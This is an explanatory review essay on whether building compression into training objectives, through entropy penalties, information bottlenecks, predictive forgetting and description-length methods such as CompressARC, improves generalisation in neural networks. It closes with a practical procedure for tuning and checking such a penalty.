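Earlier training also affects which rule a model learns from its examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of principles, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the principles in the documents. How the models generalised therefore depended on what they had learned before, much like the choice of a code or a prior, and was not settled by the examples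 or a general preference for simple rules.

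## Does building compression into the objective make better learners?

To test whether compression causes better generalisation, researchers have to impose it on one learner and compare that learner with an otherwise identical one. Since 2025 several groups have tried this using narrow layers, penalties on a network's activity, and objectives based on description length. Most report gains, but something other than compression could often explain them.

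### Penalising entropy in a language model

In *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, Fangyuan Yu penalises the *matrix-based entropy* of a language model's activity. This is roughly the logarithm of the number of directions the activity uses across the tokens of a text. For four tokens, the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits if their activity points in four perpendicular directions with equal strength, and zero if it all points the same way.

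Simply adding this entropy to the training loss often failed. The entropy fell almost to zero, and the model got worse at predicting text because its representations had lost their structure. Yu therefore alternates between two phases:

1. Minimise only the ordinary loss, until it has stopped improving for a set number of steps.
2. Minimise a weighted sum of the loss and the entropy. Return to the first phase if the loss rises too far above its lowest value in this phase, or if the entropy stops falling.

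Yu tested this on a 12-layer GPT model trained on 730 million tokens of web text, penalising layers 2 to 9. The loss on held-out text fell from 3.31 to 3.15, or 4.8%, a large gain that is equivalent to lowering perplexity from 27.4 to 23.3. The entropy of the penalised layers fell by 70% on average. But Yu gives a single figure for each method, without showing how much results vary between runs, and the alternating method has several extra settings to tune.

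In another experiment, Yu trained a GPT-2 model to multiply numbers of one to three digits and tested it on numbers of four to six digits. Alternating the phases lowered the loss on the longer problems by 35%, from 4.33 to 2.82, and hardly changed it on the short ones. However, if the losses are in nats, the usual unit, both models did worse than a model that gave each of the ten digits the same probability, which would score 2.30. In that case, the compressed model was probably just less confident in its wrong answers. Yu also found that results on the longer problems varied widely from run to run.

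Yu supports the method with a theorem that bounds the generalisation gap in terms of a layer's entropy. The proof assumes that the layers up to that point are fixed in advance, but training fits them to the same examples. The encoder that memorises its training labels is therefore a counterexample to this theorem, as it was to the 2019 conjecture about the bottleneck.

### Gains that may not come from compression

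A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts features that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from those features alone. In practice, the concept layer often carries other information about the image, which researchers call *leakage*. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* adds a penalty on the information that this layer holds about the image. The paper tests two versions of the penalty on six kinds of concept bottleneck model, with five runs of each. The table shows class accuracy for one common kind.

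| Pictures | No penalty | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| Animals | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| Assorted objects | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% |

The penalty raised accuracy on birds by 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points across all six kinds, but several models got slightly worse on animals. It reduced leakage more consistently. For the model in the table, one leakage score on birds fell from 4.7 to 2.0.

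Other results in the same paper make it doubtful that compression caused the gains in accuracy. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.9 changed accuracy on birds by at most half a point. When the researchers estimated how much information the layers held about the image, some of the ordinary models had compressed more than the penalised ones. The researchers argue that the ordinary models discard useful information along with irrelevant information. But the penalised models also have a component that adds random noise to the concepts, and noise can reduce overfitting by itself. The lowest coefficient they tested was 0.1, so the results don't show how the noisy model performs without the penalty.

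Tuning and training time had larger effects than the penalty. A model trained with one version of the penalty scored only 60.8% on birds until the researchers blocked part of the penalty's gradient, which raised the score to 72.6%. Training the ordinary model for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 79.5%, and adding the penalty raised it by another 1.1 to 1.5 points.

A narrow layer is another way to impose compression, and it raises a similar problem. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next step of a time series. Each series came from one of six systems of equations with three variables, such as the Lorenz attractor. They rotated each series at random into ten dimensions and added noise. The network fed the result into 500 units with fixed random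 connections. A trainable linear layer reduced their activity to a short list of numbers, and a linear readout made the prediction from that list.

Without the trainable layer, the network fitted its training data but failed on new rotations and on three systems it had not trained on. With the layer, it generalised to both, and Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the bottleneck is necessary.

However, the best width for the layer was ten, and wider layers did only slightly worse. A layer of width ten doesn't restrict what the network can compute. The prediction consists of ten numbers, so a direct readout from the 500 units is a 10 × 500 matrix. Any such matrix can be written as a 10 × 10 matrix times a 10 × 500 one, which is what the layer and its readout compute. Layers narrow enough to restrict the network did worse.

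So the benefit probably comes from an implicit bias in training the extra layer by gradient descent, not from the limit on its width. The layer's activity did vary mainly in three dimensions, like the original systems. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether a network could generalise on this task without such a compressed representation.

### Compressing representations after learning them

Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Why the Brain Consolidates*, propose that a learner should first store its experience in detail and compress it later, as the brain may do during sleep. They call this *predictive forgetting*. It removes information in the stored representation that does not help predict the target. The term I(X;T|Y) in Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound measures this information.

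The simplest test used an image encoder that was trained without labels and then frozen. A classifier learned from the encoder's representations of some of the training images. A small network called a refiner learned from the remaining images to adjust each representation, over several steps, so that the classifier reached a confident answer sooner. On five datasets of small images, refinement raised test accuracy and narrowed the generalisation gap. On handwritten digits, a stronger variational bottleneck or more dropout also narrowed the gap, but lowered accuracy. However, the refiner learned from labels that the classifier had not used, so the extra supervision may explain part of the gain.

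Another experiment varied the size of the representation. The network stored a code for each CIFAR-10 photograph, turned the code back into an image, and encoded that image again under a stronger penalty on large activations. Re-encoding helped little when the codes had fewer than 64 numbers. With 256 or more, a classifier trained on the original codes overfitted, and one trained on the compressed codes was more accurate on new images. As in the shrinkage examples, the penalty helped most when the learner had a lot of freedom relative to its data.

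Fountas and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model's *cache*, which stores a *key* and a *value* for each earlier token. Later tokens use the key to find the earlier token, and the value holds the content they retrieve. In *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025), a smaller network rewrites part of this cache whenever the model finishes a line of reasoning. It changes only the entries for recent steps and those that the model has just recalled.

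Fountas and colleagues attached such a network to a frozen Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights and trained it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gap between training and test perplexity stayed small, whereas it widened when they fine-tuned the language model itself. This is weak evidence for compression, because a small gap has no value by itself and a smaller network has less capacity to memorise. The network changed the values at every step and the keys hardly at all. This shows where the edits happen but not that they compress anything, because an entry can change without losing information.

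### Rewarding structure in a representation

*Compositional Objectives* takes nearly the opposite approach. In this work, from September 2026, an image encoder learns to maximise a stand-in for epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. Zhang and Levin had proposed the stand-in the same year. A fixed random network computes features of each image, and ridge regression predicts the encoder's output from those features. The score is

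½ Σⱼ log₂(1 + η sⱼ²),

where the sⱼ are the singular values of the regression's weight matrix, meaning its strength in each independent direction, and η is a constant. Unlike epiplexity, this is easy to compute for each batch and gives a gradient.

Suppose η = 1 and the squared strengths add up to 4. The score is 1.16 bits if they are all in one direction and 2 bits if they are spread equally over four. The objective therefore favours representations that use many directions. The researchers prove that using many directions isn't enough to make a representation useful. Two representations can have the same score even though one allows perfect classification and the other does no better than chance, because the score doesn't depend on what the directions encode.

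One study trained encoders on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet for ten epochs, with two runs for each objective. A linear classifier using the frozen encoder's output identified 3.2% of new images correctly. When the fixed network received only partly masked images, accuracy rose to 7.0%. A variant that rewarded predictable representations used about 27 effective directions instead of 175, and was less accurate on six of seven classification tests. All these encoders are weak compared with the unpenalised network that Zhang and colleagues trained with labels in 2016, which reached 59.8% on ImageNet, so it is unclear whether the differences would persist in a competitive system.

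### Solving puzzles by minimising description length

Minimising description length has had clearer success on ARC-AGI-1, a test of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver gets two guesses at the output for a new input.

*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) applied a two-part code to these puzzles, using hand-designed grid models. For one puzzle, replacing the starting model with one that captured the rule increased the model's length from 18 to 127. The length of the data given the model fell from 12,359 to 1,711, with each example counted ten times. The new model predicted the output grids completely, so they added nothing to the 1,711.

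Searching for such models is slow because there are so many candidates. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, which replaces the search with gradient descent. The aim is a short program that prints all the grids in a puzzle, including the missing one. The program must reproduce the known grids exactly, but it can put anything in the missing grid. If the shortest way to produce the known grids is to use the hidden rule, the same program should also fill in the right answer.

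For each puzzle, the method starts with a new network of 76,000 random weights and a bell curve for each number in a list z, which is the network's input. It then repeats these steps 2,000 times:

1. Draw z from the current bell curves.
2. Run the network on z to get a probability for each colour in every cell of every grid.
3. Compute the KL divergence from the current bell curves to standard ones. This is approximately the number of bits needed to send z.
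4. Add the log-loss on the known grids, which is the number of bits needed to correct the network's errors.
5. Adjust the weights and the bell curves to reduce the total.

The method saves the missing grids the network produces along the way and submits the two most frequent, giving less weight to early and uncertain answers. The objective has the same form as Hinton and van Camp's free energy, but the KL term applies to the network's input rather than its weights.

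In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes according to the side of the grid they are on. The input z had 18 parts, and training reduced the information in 14 of them to zero. The other four encoded the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, much as a person might describe the rule.

The total leaves out the weights, so it is not a complete description length. At 32 bits each, the weights would take 2.4 million bits, while a grid of 10 × 10 cells in ten colours takes 332 bits to write out. Liao and Gu call this omission "somewhat reckless" and note that compressing the weights would add a term much like weight decay. They also made errors count for more than the KL term because this worked better, so the method still has a coefficient to tune.

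Much of the method's ability comes from its architecture. Liao and Gu designed it so that rotating, reflecting or recolouring a puzzle changes the answer in the same way, and added layers for operations such as extending a line. They used the public training puzzles to guide this design, though the network never trains on them. The system can crop shapes and join dots, but it can't count or repeat an operation many times. The architecture works as a description language suited to these puzzles, and the method finds short descriptions in that language.

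The table compares its score with others that Liao and Gu list. The scores come from different sets of test puzzles, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Training data | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, a standard image network | The puzzle itself | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% |
| Brute-force search over rules | None | 40% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | ARC puzzles | 40.3% |
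| OpenAI's o3 (2024) | Internet-scale data | 87.5% |

A score of 20% with no pretraining is remarkable, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the work won third place among the competition's papers. But the U-Net lacks both the special layers and the description-length objective, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

Large pretrained models were already far ahead in 2024, when o3 scored 87.5%, but Liao and Gu put the cost of that result at over $200 of computing per puzzle. CompressARC needs about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card. It shows how far a learner can get from a single puzzle with a suitable human-designed architecture, but not that adding a similar objective would improve a model trained on trillions of tokens.

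### Why large-scale training keeps to simple penalties

None of these studies reports that a frontier developer uses its method, although developers publish little about how they train their models. The largest model trained from scratch on text in these studies was Yu's, which was trained on 730 million tokens. SmolLM2, a small model by current standards, was trained on about 15,000 times as many tokens. None of these papers mentions another group replicating the gains.

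Developers likely keep to weight decay and KL penalties partly because they need less computation. Weight decay takes one multiplication per weight at each step. Matrix-based entropy compares every token in a text with every other, so a text of 4,096 tokens gives a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at each penalised layer. A developer could use that computing power for more training or a larger model, so the penalty is worth using only if it improves the model more than either would.

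Compression objectives are also harder to tune. Developers can't do dozens of full-size training runs, so they need settings that carry over from small models, and a method with several thresholds has more settings to get wrong. Yu's first attempt, which used a constant entropy penalty, failed badly. There is also little overfitting to remove when nearly all the text is new, and where data are scarce, a compression penalty has to compete with well-tuned weight decay and ensembling.

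### How to choose and check a penalty

The best penalty for one kind of generalisation can be a poor choice for another, so a builder first has to decide which kind matters. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026) gives an example from particle physics. A transformer with 1.26 million weights learned to distinguish sprays of particles produced by gluons from those produced by W bosons. The penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1, discouraged the model from changing its answer when the same spray was described from a moving point of view. The table shows the probability that the model ranks a random pair of sprays correctly, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 0.5.

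| Particles to tell apart from gluons | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| W bosons, as in training | 0.988 | 0.985 |
| Z bosons, which are similar | 0.936 | 0.943 |
| Top quarks, which are very different | 0.418 | 0.532 |

Someone who tested only on W bosons would have dropped the penalty. The Z boson results gave some reason to keep it, though the gain was about as large as the variation between runs. On top quarks the gain was much larger, but even the penalised model did little better than guessing.

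A reasonable procedure is as follows:

1. **Hold out data that test the goal.** For new examples from the same source, a random sample will do. For a different source, hold out whole sources, such as all the emails from one office. For later learning, fine-tune each candidate on a sample task and measure the result. Keep a second held-out set for the final comparison, because repeated use of the first will make the chosen model look better than it is.
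2. **Train without the penalty.** If training loss and same-source test loss are almost equal, there is little overfitting for the penalty to remove. It may still help with a different source or with later learning.
3. **Sweep the coefficient.** Include zero, and multiply by about three each time until the results clearly get worse. If the best value is at the end of the range, extend the range. Retune the learning rate and the length of training for at least the most promising values, since the best settings often change together.
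4. **Tune the baseline equally.** Give it the same number of trials and the same computing power, and include ordinary weight decay. If the new method adds noise, layers or labelled data, train another baseline that has these additions but a coefficient of zero.
5. **Repeat the best settings with new random seeds.** Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If a builder tries ten values of a useless penalty and keeps the best, it will appear to gain about 0.8 points on average. New runs of the chosen setting and the baseline remove this advantage.

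During the sweep, the builder can use these signs to judge whether the penalty is too weak or too strong:

| Measurement | Too weak | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Close to its value without the penalty | Much higher than without the penalty |
| Held-out loss | Falls, then rises as training continues | Stays high, close to the training loss |
| Information or entropy, if penalised | Hardly changes | Falls almost to zero |

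The signs in the last row can appear before the final results. In CompressARC, when the information in a necessary part of z fell to zero, that part never recovered and the method usually missed the answer. Liao and Gu suggest keeping the information above a minimum early in training and lowering that minimum later. They tried a fixed minimum, but it didn't help.

If the held-out results hardly change across a wide range of coefficients, as with the concept bottleneck models, the penalty may not have caused the gain. A baseline with a coefficient of zero can settle this. If it does just as well, the builder can leave out the penalty and keep the other changes.
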